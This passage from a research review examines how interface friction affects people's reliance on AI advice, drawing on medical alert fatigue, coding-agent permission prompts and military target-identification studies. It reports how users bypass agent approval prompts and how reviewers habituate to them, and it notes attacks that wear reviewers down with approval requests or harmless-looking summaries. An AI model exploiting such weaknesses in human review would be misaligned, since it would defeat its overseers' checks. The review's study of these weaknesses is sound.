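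It is also unclear why the assumptions prompt did better than what-if. Ghosh and colleagues think that assumptions are easier to examine, because users don't have to imagine a different plan and trace its consequences. But the assumptions prompt also gave users more specific help. A language model had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a general template. Some of the benefit may have come from these suggestions about where to look.

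According to the abstract, users also found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In the interviews, six of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions prompt overall and four preferred what-if.

### Considering how the answer could be wrong

Medicine has long relied on a similar question, "What else could this be?", but training doctors to ask it has had disappointing results. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino et al., 2014) compared medical students trained in such strategies with untrained students. The test cases made it easy to stop looking after finding one problem, or to choose a diagnosis that came readily to mind. The trained students did no better, which is consistent with the minor effects of such training that Croskerry and colleagues noted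 in 2013.

Despite this result, a question built into the interface might still help, if only because students would not have to remember to ask it. Another difficulty is that a forced question can only bring out knowledge the user already has. A student who doesn't know that a blood clot in the lung can cause chest pain cannot suggest it as an alternative, even if the software requires one.

Training did reduce errors in the NASA experiment, but that was an easier test. The students in it learned about automation errors just before using one aid, and they had accurate gauges to check it against. A medical student has to notice what is misleading in an unfamiliar case and also know the right diagnosis.

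### Software that argues back

If users cannot think of an objection, software can supply one. A reflection machine asks questions about the user's decision instead of recommending one. It might ask a doctor who has decided to send a patient home how that decision fits with the patient's fast heartbeat. This resembles a critiquing system, but a reflection machine does not have to label the doctor's decision wrong. Ghosh and colleagues mention a taxonomy of Socratic questions, by Fischer and colleagues, that such software could use. The taxonomy should help designers write questions, but it is not evidence that the questions improve decisions.

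A "judicial" protocol goes further by presenting a case for each possible answer, as opposing lawyers would, and leaving the user to decide. The user doesn't have to think of the alternatives and has no single recommendation to accept. Seeing competing cases also makes it clearer that an explanation can be an argument for a conclusion rather than a neutral account of the evidence.

*Dissenting Explanations* tested a related idea on people trying to identify deceptive reviews. Two models can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular review. The researchers showed people a conflicting prediction with its own explanation. This reduced overreliance without reducing overall accuracy, so people must also have rejected more correct predictions, as in the 2021 experiment.

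The main risk of presenting opposing cases is that a strong recommendation may look no better supported than the alternative. Suppose people would otherwise accept every yes-or-no recommendation, and an opposing case persuades them to reject half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. If the machine is right in 70 cases out of 100, they avoid 15 errors and make 7 new ones, so they get 78 right. If the machine is right in 90, they avoid 5 errors and make 9 new ones, so the number they get right falls from 90 to 86.

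A system that always argues for both sides will sometimes have to make a persuasive case for an unsupported answer. Showing a dissenting case only when competent models disagree should reduce this risk. But models trained on the same data may share the same errors, in which case no dissent will appear when the user most needs it.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives some of the reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest. Suppose software recommends a route and estimates that it will take 40 minutes. A full explanation might list the time for every stretch of road, while a partial one might omit two stretches, whose times the user has to look up on the map and add. The user should then notice if the total is wrong or the software missed a road.

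In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but not compared with full explanations.

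That is a modest result for a forcing function, since leaving something out is meant to make people think more than they would with the full explanation. The effort of checking an answer may help explain the result. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, ran five studies with 731 people. They found that overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money people stood to gain. They suggest that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make the answer much easier to check.

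In tasks such as finding a path or correcting a sentence, a full explanation can make checking quite easy. Removing part of it forces people to do some work but also makes checking harder, and the two effects may cancel out. Partial explanations look more promising where users tend to ignore a full explanation and can work out the missing part quickly. They may also help people learn, as an explanation without a recommendation did in the nutrition experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*

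A designer also has to choose which part of the explanation to leave out. If the error is in the part still shown, a user may complete the explanation perfectly and still accept a wrong answer. The designer cannot know in advance where the AI will go wrong, so the best part to leave out is probably one the user can check against independent evidence.

### Answers that are partly wrong

All four demands are harder to apply when the AI produces text, because a user can accept some of it and reject the rest. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied 34 employees of a large company who wrote answers to questions about topics such as parental leave and travel. Each person completed eight tasks, working from a company document and an AI answer. Half of the AI answers contained hallucinations, plausible statements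 that the document did not support.

The researchers tested three forcing steps, none of which required people to give a reason. One group wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's, another read the document first, and a third saw coloured highlights on the passages most similar to the AI's answer. Each person had the assigned step in half of their tasks. The steps did not significantly improve the quality of the answers or reduce the use of hallucinated text. But people used AI text in only 13% of the tasks where it contained hallucinations, compared with 92% of the other tasks, so there was little overreliance to reduce.

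Some people mistakenly added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. In a task about booking a hotel for a personal trip, for example, one person copied the AI's false statement that employees could use the corporate credit card, then added the correct instruction to use a personal one. A system that recorded only whether the user accepted or rejected the AI's answer would not capture this mistake.

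Asking the writer for a single reason to accept the whole text would probably not expose the false statement about the corporate card either, because the writer could truthfully point to the correct half. Requiring a link from each factual statement to the sentence in the document that supports it would be more suitable, because the false statement would have no sentence to link to. This would take much longer for a long report, so a designer might require links only for the statements that would do the most harm if wrong.

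## User dislike, uneven benefit and habituation

In the experiments described so far, participants could not switch off the forcing step, and most saw it no more than a few dozen times. At work, people can often disable such a step or find a way around it, and those who keep it may see it thousands of times. The best evidence on how people respond under these conditions comes from two common kinds of interruption, alerts about dangerous prescriptions and permission requests in AI coding tools. Most of these need only a click and demand less thought than a commit-first design, so they are only indirect evidence about stricter forcing functions.

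### Getting around the step

AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask for permission before running a command, because a bad one can delete files or leak data. Users often avoid these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed altogether.

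*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, for example through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever commands the script contains. Since the collection includes only incidents, it doesn't measure how often bypassing the prompts does harm.

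Clinicians do similar things with hospital record systems. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes users who bypass required steps when they feel the system constrains their work. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, reviewed a decade of research and found that such workarounds often look helpful at first but frequently endanger patients. In a commit-first design, the obvious workaround is to enter any answer just to reveal the machine's. Designers could check the records for first answers that arrive within a second or two and are no more accurate than guesses.

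Users who avoid the prompts may still keep some control. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes this increase as small. Some of them have apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is drifting off course, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already run a command that deletes a database.

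### What users' ratings can tell a designer

La Rosa and Beretta warn that excessive friction can cause both frustration and habituation, and they want researchers to measure more than user satisfaction. Some evidence supports using broader measures. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people gave the highest helpfulness ratings to a combination of prompts that did not significantly reduce overreliance.

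*AI Watchdog* shows that people may also fail to notice when an intervention helps them. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example by favouring a brand. People without protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. People whom a separate program warned at the moment of steering followed 53.7%, significantly fewer, but they did not report significantly more awareness of the manipulation. Another group, which received the same warnings but also had to write a reply, followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Each group had about 30 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of the written reply in either direction.

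Still, complaints can be well founded, and they can help designers identify false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital whose software issued 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions in about three years. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them and went ahead with the order. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half the alerts.

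Dislike also affects how long people keep using a step. Suppose a strict step, when switched on, prevents 16 of every 100 acceptances of wrong advice and a mild one prevents 8. If users leave the strict step on for 40% of decisions and the mild one for 90%, the strict step prevents about 6 and the mild one about 7. A short experiment with compulsory steps would favour the strict one.

An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM expects professionals in medicine or law to accept friction more readily than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems. Professionals do have more to lose from a mistake, but many people who bypass prompts in Claude Code are software developers at work, so professional responsibility is evidently not always enough to make people accept friction.

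### Who benefits

The 2021 experiment gave weak evidence that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, more than it helps others. Research in other fields makes the idea plausible. Buçinca and colleagues cite consistent findings that these people look for more information and process it more deeply, and an earlier result that they gain more from an explanation shown without a recommendation.

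In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a much more serious task, in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This suggests that interrupting people does not by itself make them willing to think, which is a reason for caution about Buçinca and colleagues' idea of stricter forcing for this group.

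The benefit may depend as much on the kind of error as on the kind of person. In the 2021 experiment, an attentive participant could see that the AI had missed the rice on the plate. A bias against a group of people may not be visible in a single case. Someone who pauses over a recommendation to call the police sees only one emergency, and calling the police may well be defensible there. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many cases, so thinking longer about one would not reveal it.

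In a similar experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Without AI, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

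When the algorithm flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending an action, both clinicians and non-experts kept to their original, unbiased decisions. They still had to choose the response themselves, which is also the aim of a forcing function, but they didn't have to wait or write anything. The experiment did not test forcing, so it cannot show whether professionals gain more from it than non-experts. Professionals have more knowledge to draw on during a pause, but a pause helps little if nothing in the case conflicts with the advice.

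### Alerts that clinicians override

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. The usual example is doctors dismissing prescribing software's warnings about dangerous drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

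Wrongly overriding an alert is underreliance and approving a coding agent's bad command is overreliance, but both have the same cause if people are taking the quickest way past an interruption. An override rate can't show whether they are, because doctors who read alerts and doctors who ignore them can have the same rate. For example, if 10 alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who reads every alert carefully will override the other 90. A doctor who reads none and overrides 90 at random will also have a 90% override rate, but will on average dismiss 9 of the 10 that matter.

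Researchers therefore ask experts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* that 68.2% of a sample of overrides from primary care were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives a range from 29.4% to 100%, depending partly on the type of alert. Many overrides are good decisions, but nearly a third of those in Slight and colleagues' sample were inappropriate, and these are the cases that the alerts exist to catch.

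Evidence that repetition itself reduces attention is harder to find in hospital records. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that each additional alert was more likely to be overridden. These alerts about common painkillers, based on patients' genes, also appeared for refills, so many of the later ones concerned a drug that the patient was already taking without trouble and were sensible to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. These were self-reports, and wards with many alerts may differ in other ways.

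Computer security researchers have measured attention more directly. In the 2018 paper *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to follow people's responses to security warnings over time. According to *AI Watchdog*, people habituated to repeated warnings. Measures like eye tracking can distinguish someone who reads a warning and decides to ignore it from someone who no longer looks.

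Asking for a reason does not solve the problem if users can choose a stock phrase. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%, followed by a promise to adjust the dose, at 27.1%. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found that the usual reasons revealed little about alert fatigue. Some doctors at the Saudi hospital surely did monitor their patients. A hospital could find out how many by checking whether a blood test followed, which would also give doctors a reason to answer truthfully.

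### A stop that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

Designers can make alerts harder to dismiss if doctors dismiss them too easily. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the danger of combining them was well established. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

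Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, describes the intervention as a "nearly hard stop". A hard stop blocks the order completely, while a soft stop only displays a warning. This one blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could either state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or bypass the software by calling the pharmacist.

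The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to the stop or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the interaction. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert it triggered.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
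| Did not reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The stop had a very large effect on prescribing. But the researchers also found that it had delayed treatment for four patients in that group, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months, slightly ahead of schedule.

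The same board had at first objected to the trial because its members thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. They allowed the study on condition that someone monitored it for harm. Without that monitoring, the delays might have gone unnoticed.

The main measure could not have revealed them, because it counted a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success if the order did not reappear within ten minutes. Compared with usual practice, the stop prevented about 85 additional reorders, or roughly 21 for each known delay. The trial did not measure how many of those 85 patients would have bled or how badly, so it cannot show whether preventing the reorders justified the delays. Some patients do need both drugs. About 300 a year still received them at the Pennsylvania hospitals after the trial, when the software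 had returned to prompting a call from a pharmacist.

The trial also provides little evidence about habituation, because the stop was rare. The intervention group had about one analysed alert for every five clinicians, so most of them never saw the stop and few can have grown used to it. Clinicians who saw such a stop every day might have learned to enter the pneumonia indication automatically.

These delays were an exception among published studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It mentions one other case in which changing doctors' behaviour may have done harm. Surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

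### Approving what a coding agent does

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Like a high override rate, this number is ambiguous, because most commands are safe and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in words, so they do not approve everything automatically. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.

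Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline, within a single session, is consistent with habituation. Some of it may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were faster and less careful from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less vigilant throughout. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. Even with these caveats, a safeguard that misses six of every seven obvious dangers is weak.

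In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change over months. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents in public software projects. The 11,429 reviews spanned seven months in 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
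| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

When the researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, but the increase was still significant. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

The agents may simply have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the code. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so received better code than newcomers. The researchers regard the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, particularly because it was larger among reviewers whose approvals rose more. That pattern would probably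 arise anyway, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, the study cannot distinguish growing carelessness from justified trust.

Interviews and surveys cannot settle the matter either, but they make carelessness more plausible. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful as they got used to the tools. They clicked past prompts they recognised and sometimes skipped review entirely under time pressure. Attackers could exploit this, and the Singapore Consensus mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

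### Remedies

Interrupting people less often has the best support. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, where the software issued alerts only for drug combinations that experts considered high-risk. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. This is better evidence than a lower override rate because it concerns the drugs patients were given. TechTarget quotes a review that mentions one study in which clinicians accepted hard stops well, probably because the stops were rare.

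Cutting the number of alerts may still leave too many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved. But only about 4 of the original 48 alerts were clinically significant, so even if the redesign kept all 4, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 would be insignificant.

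Software could learn from each user's past responses which interruptions to drop, and the review that cites the nurses' study notes that such systems have worked in single hospitals. But users may dismiss interruptions out of fatigue, so their past responses may not show which ones are useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a similar argument about permissions that adapt to past approvals, noting that a user who approved fifty commands without reading them has not shown that they want such commands to run without approval. It is safer to decide when to interrupt based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

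Changing a warning's appearance also helps, at least in computer security, where it slowed habituation but did not prevent it. *AI Watchdog* cites two other security experiments. In one, people ignored warnings much less when they appeared at a quiet moment instead of in the middle of another task. In the other, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. None of these experiments involved AI recommendations. For a justification requirement, varying the question would probably help more than varying the colour of the box, because users would have to give a new answer.

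Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that test whether a reviewer is paying attention. Anthropic's planted command was one, but the company used it to measure attention, and its testers saw only one each, so the experiment does not show whether regular seeding would keep people alert. Seeding would at least reveal inattention that is hard to detect from ordinary records. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. They will see a dangerous one about once in 20 working days, which is far too rare to estimate what share they catch. Two seeded errors a day would provide 40 tests in the same period. The system has to make sure that an approved test never takes effect, and reviewers may start to treat anything alarming as a test.

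Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, three remedies for code review: rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects that later appeared. Feedback on defects could show whether a reviewer's trust is justified or careless, which approval rates cannot do. But when errors are rare, nearly all the feedback will confirm that approving was right, and a reviewer who sees months of it may become less careful. Feedback on seeded errors would avoid this because reviewers would promptly learn about each one they had missed.

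## How soldiers use machine advice when identifying targets

Forcing functions often make people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. They therefore suit soldiers only if soldiers already accept too many wrong recommendations. Legal and ethical writers on military AI often assume that soldiers do. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that these writers seldom have evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, which may be common when the stakes are high. Experiments on military users and target-identification aids have produced conflicting results.

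Both kinds of error can lead a soldier to attack the wrong person:

| Machine's label | Truth | Soldier's response | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Friendly | Accepts | Overreliance | Attacks a friend |
| Friendly | Hostile | Accepts | Overreliance | Spares an enemy |
| Hostile | Hostile | Rejects | Underreliance | Spares an enemy |
| Friendly | Friendly | Rejects | Underreliance | Attacks a friend |

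A step that makes soldiers more sceptical of every label will prevent some attacks on friendly forces but cause others, because soldiers will also doubt correct "friend" labels. Deciding whether to add such a step is simpler for a system that only proposes targets, because rejecting its advice cannot cause an attack. Rejecting it can still lead to deaths if the target was a real threat.

### West Point cadets and civilians

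Kahn and colleagues compared future officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a short online survey for a little course credit. They looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Five of these were easier, and the other five completely hid one of the identifying features.

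After most answers, the cadets received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

The 702 civilians had done the same task in 2022, in a study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias depended on people's background in AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The comparison with cadets included only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

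The main results come from the easier pictures with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of the chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

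The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all answers given with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. An overreliance rate should count only answers given with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. On that basis, cadets overrelied on the AI in 20 of roughly 258 answers (8%), and civilians in 143 of roughly 796 (18%). The statistical model's estimates, which also use only these answers, are almost the same after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

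Even the higher figures leave out some cases where people accepted wrong advice. If someone had already given the wrong answer and the AI then agreed, there was nothing to switch, so the researchers counted that person as having correctly rejected the advice.

The same problem affects the figures for correct advice much more. Kahn and colleagues classify every failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion. But the 516 answers are about as many as one would expect if the researchers included every easier picture with AI advice, even when the cadet and the AI had agreed from the start. If so, cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, or 89%, but in most of those 229 cases the cadet had probably already given the right answer.

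Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well here, roughly 200 of the 229 already had the right answer. About 60 cadets would then have received right advice that contradicted their answer, and only about 30 of them rejected it. Civilians got 52% right in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many more of their unchanged answers were probably wrong. The near-identical 44% and 45% are therefore not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm, or that aversion was a bigger problem than overreliance. The paper acknowledges that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

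The adviser was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so ignoring it would have been sensible. Participants did not know this, and their only information about its reliability was the survey's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, while civilians switched about equally often either way. Cadets therefore paid more attention to the description, although it was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

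Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups also did the task three years apart, and the civilians came from nine countries. Civilians tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets tended slightly to disagree.

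Every participant answered before seeing the advice, as in a commit-first design. This order may explain some of their resistance to wrong advice, since the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study also rarely changed an answer they had recorded. But the target-identification study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show how much answering first contributed.

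### A replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes a more realistic test. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information from either the replica or human intelligence officers.

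Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to test whether people defer more to AI or to human analysts. This comparison doesn't measure whether they accept too many wrong recommendations. If people approved 70% of the strikes that officers recommended and 60% of identical strikes that the AI recommended, when only half were justified, they would be approving too many from both, and their lower trust in the AI would bring them closer to the right number. The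 experiments are good evidence that these participants did not defer more to the AI than to humans, but much weaker evidence that they rejected too much good advice.

The effect of the extra information can be interpreted in more than one way. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the algorithm's recommendations. A reader's comment on the same page says that the second experiment repeated the comparison between AI and human analysts with three points of source data added. Participants may have checked those data and found them convincing, or they may have concluded that a system that shows its sources must be competent, which is how Buçinca and colleagues explain why explanations can increase overreliance. Planting errors in the recommendations would help distinguish these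 possibilities, because only people who check the data should reject more of the bad strikes.

The same comment lists personal characteristics associated with approving more strikes, including being male, being politically conservative and feeling vengeful towards the adversary. Prompting someone to consider how the algorithm might be wrong would do little to reduce their desire for revenge.

### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

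*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), an earlier laboratory study, found more overreliance than underreliance. It concerned devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and identify it as a friend if it replies, but the experiment used a simpler aid. In the experiment, 91 college students looked at 226 photographs of military training land and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier.

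*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes the procedure. The students saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second. An aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time then reported whether it had detected a soldier, and the students answered with no time limit. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. Because there were only two possible answers, these are roughly the overreliance and underreliance rates, although the researchers derived them from a statistical model instead of counting errors.

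The researchers concluded that students misused the aid more than they neglected it, whatever its accuracy. But anyone who gives a useful aid any weight will tend to make more errors when it is wrong, so the difference between 27% and 13% does not by itself show that the students relied on it too much. The number of errors of each kind also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If the two rates were the same at every level of accuracy, 100 photographs would produce roughly these results:

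| Accuracy of the aid | Errors from following it | Errors from rejecting it | Students' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 8 | 81 |
| 75% | 7 | 10 | 84 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 | 86 |

With the most accurate aid, students would make twelve errors by rejecting its advice and three by following it, and they would do better to copy every answer. A forcing function could prevent at most the three errors from overreliance and might add to the twelve from underreliance. It would still be worth considering if the three errors were far more harmful than the twelve.

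Dzindolet and colleagues compared these results with those of similar experiments in which students recorded an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the aid's. After 200 photographs, these students chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves.

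The Army report attributes the difference to the order of the answers, which fits other evidence that people who commit to an answer first make less use of good advice. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of committing first, because it is between separate experiments and because a single choice about a reward differs from accepting or rejecting advice on each photograph.

### Soldiers in virtual reality

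The US Army later tested simulated target-recognition aids on active-duty soldiers. In the first experiment, reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded an entry point. A figure in camouflage walked towards them from 50 or 100 metres away, and they judged from its pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some patterns mixed friendly and enemy camouflage. The soldiers also had to report any civilian who appeared in a window.

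Each soldier did the task under three conditions: with a yellow box around the approaching figure, with a soft yellow glow, and with no aid. The aid also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians on the street, and the researchers told the soldiers to ignore those. Neither kind of highlighting had much effect on how well soldiers noticed the figure, identified it or spotted the civilian. This result is weak evidence about overreliance, because the aid highlighted people without labelling them as friends or enemies.

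In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) added an estimate of the probability that a figure was an enemy, shown above it as a partly filled bar or row of ten dots. The researchers encouraged quick decisions by displaying a running score and occasionally ending a trial early, for instance by having an enemy shoot. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis includes 29 of them.

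The estimate did not clearly change the overall error rate. It did seem to change the kind of error soldiers made with distant figures in unmixed camouflage:

| Share of decisions that were wrong (unmixed camouflage) | No estimate | Bar | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near figure, soldier chose "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Near figure, soldier chose "friend" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Distant figure, soldier chose "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
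| Distant figure, soldier chose "friend" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

Without the estimate, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to training in avoiding friendly fire. With the estimate, they remained cautious about near figures but not distant ones, and at least a third of their "enemy" decisions about distant figures were wrong. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes at close range and relied more on the display at a distance.

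These percentages are imprecise because the sample was small. The paper's interval for the bar's 39% does not contain 39%, presumably because of a misprint, although a separate comparison in the paper is consistent with the 39% figure. The paper also does not report how often the display was wrong when soldiers made their decisions, so readers cannot calculate an overreliance rate.

It is still worrying that soldiers seem to have relied on the display most when it was least accurate, since its accuracy improved as the figure approached. They decided after 3.3 seconds on average, and waiting a little longer would have given them both a better view and a better estimate.

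Speed may have affected accuracy more than the display did. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average and misidentified 6.6% of figures in unmixed camouflage. In the faster version, the error rate was about 27%. Different soldiers took part and the researchers changed other features of the task, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

### Shoot or hold fire

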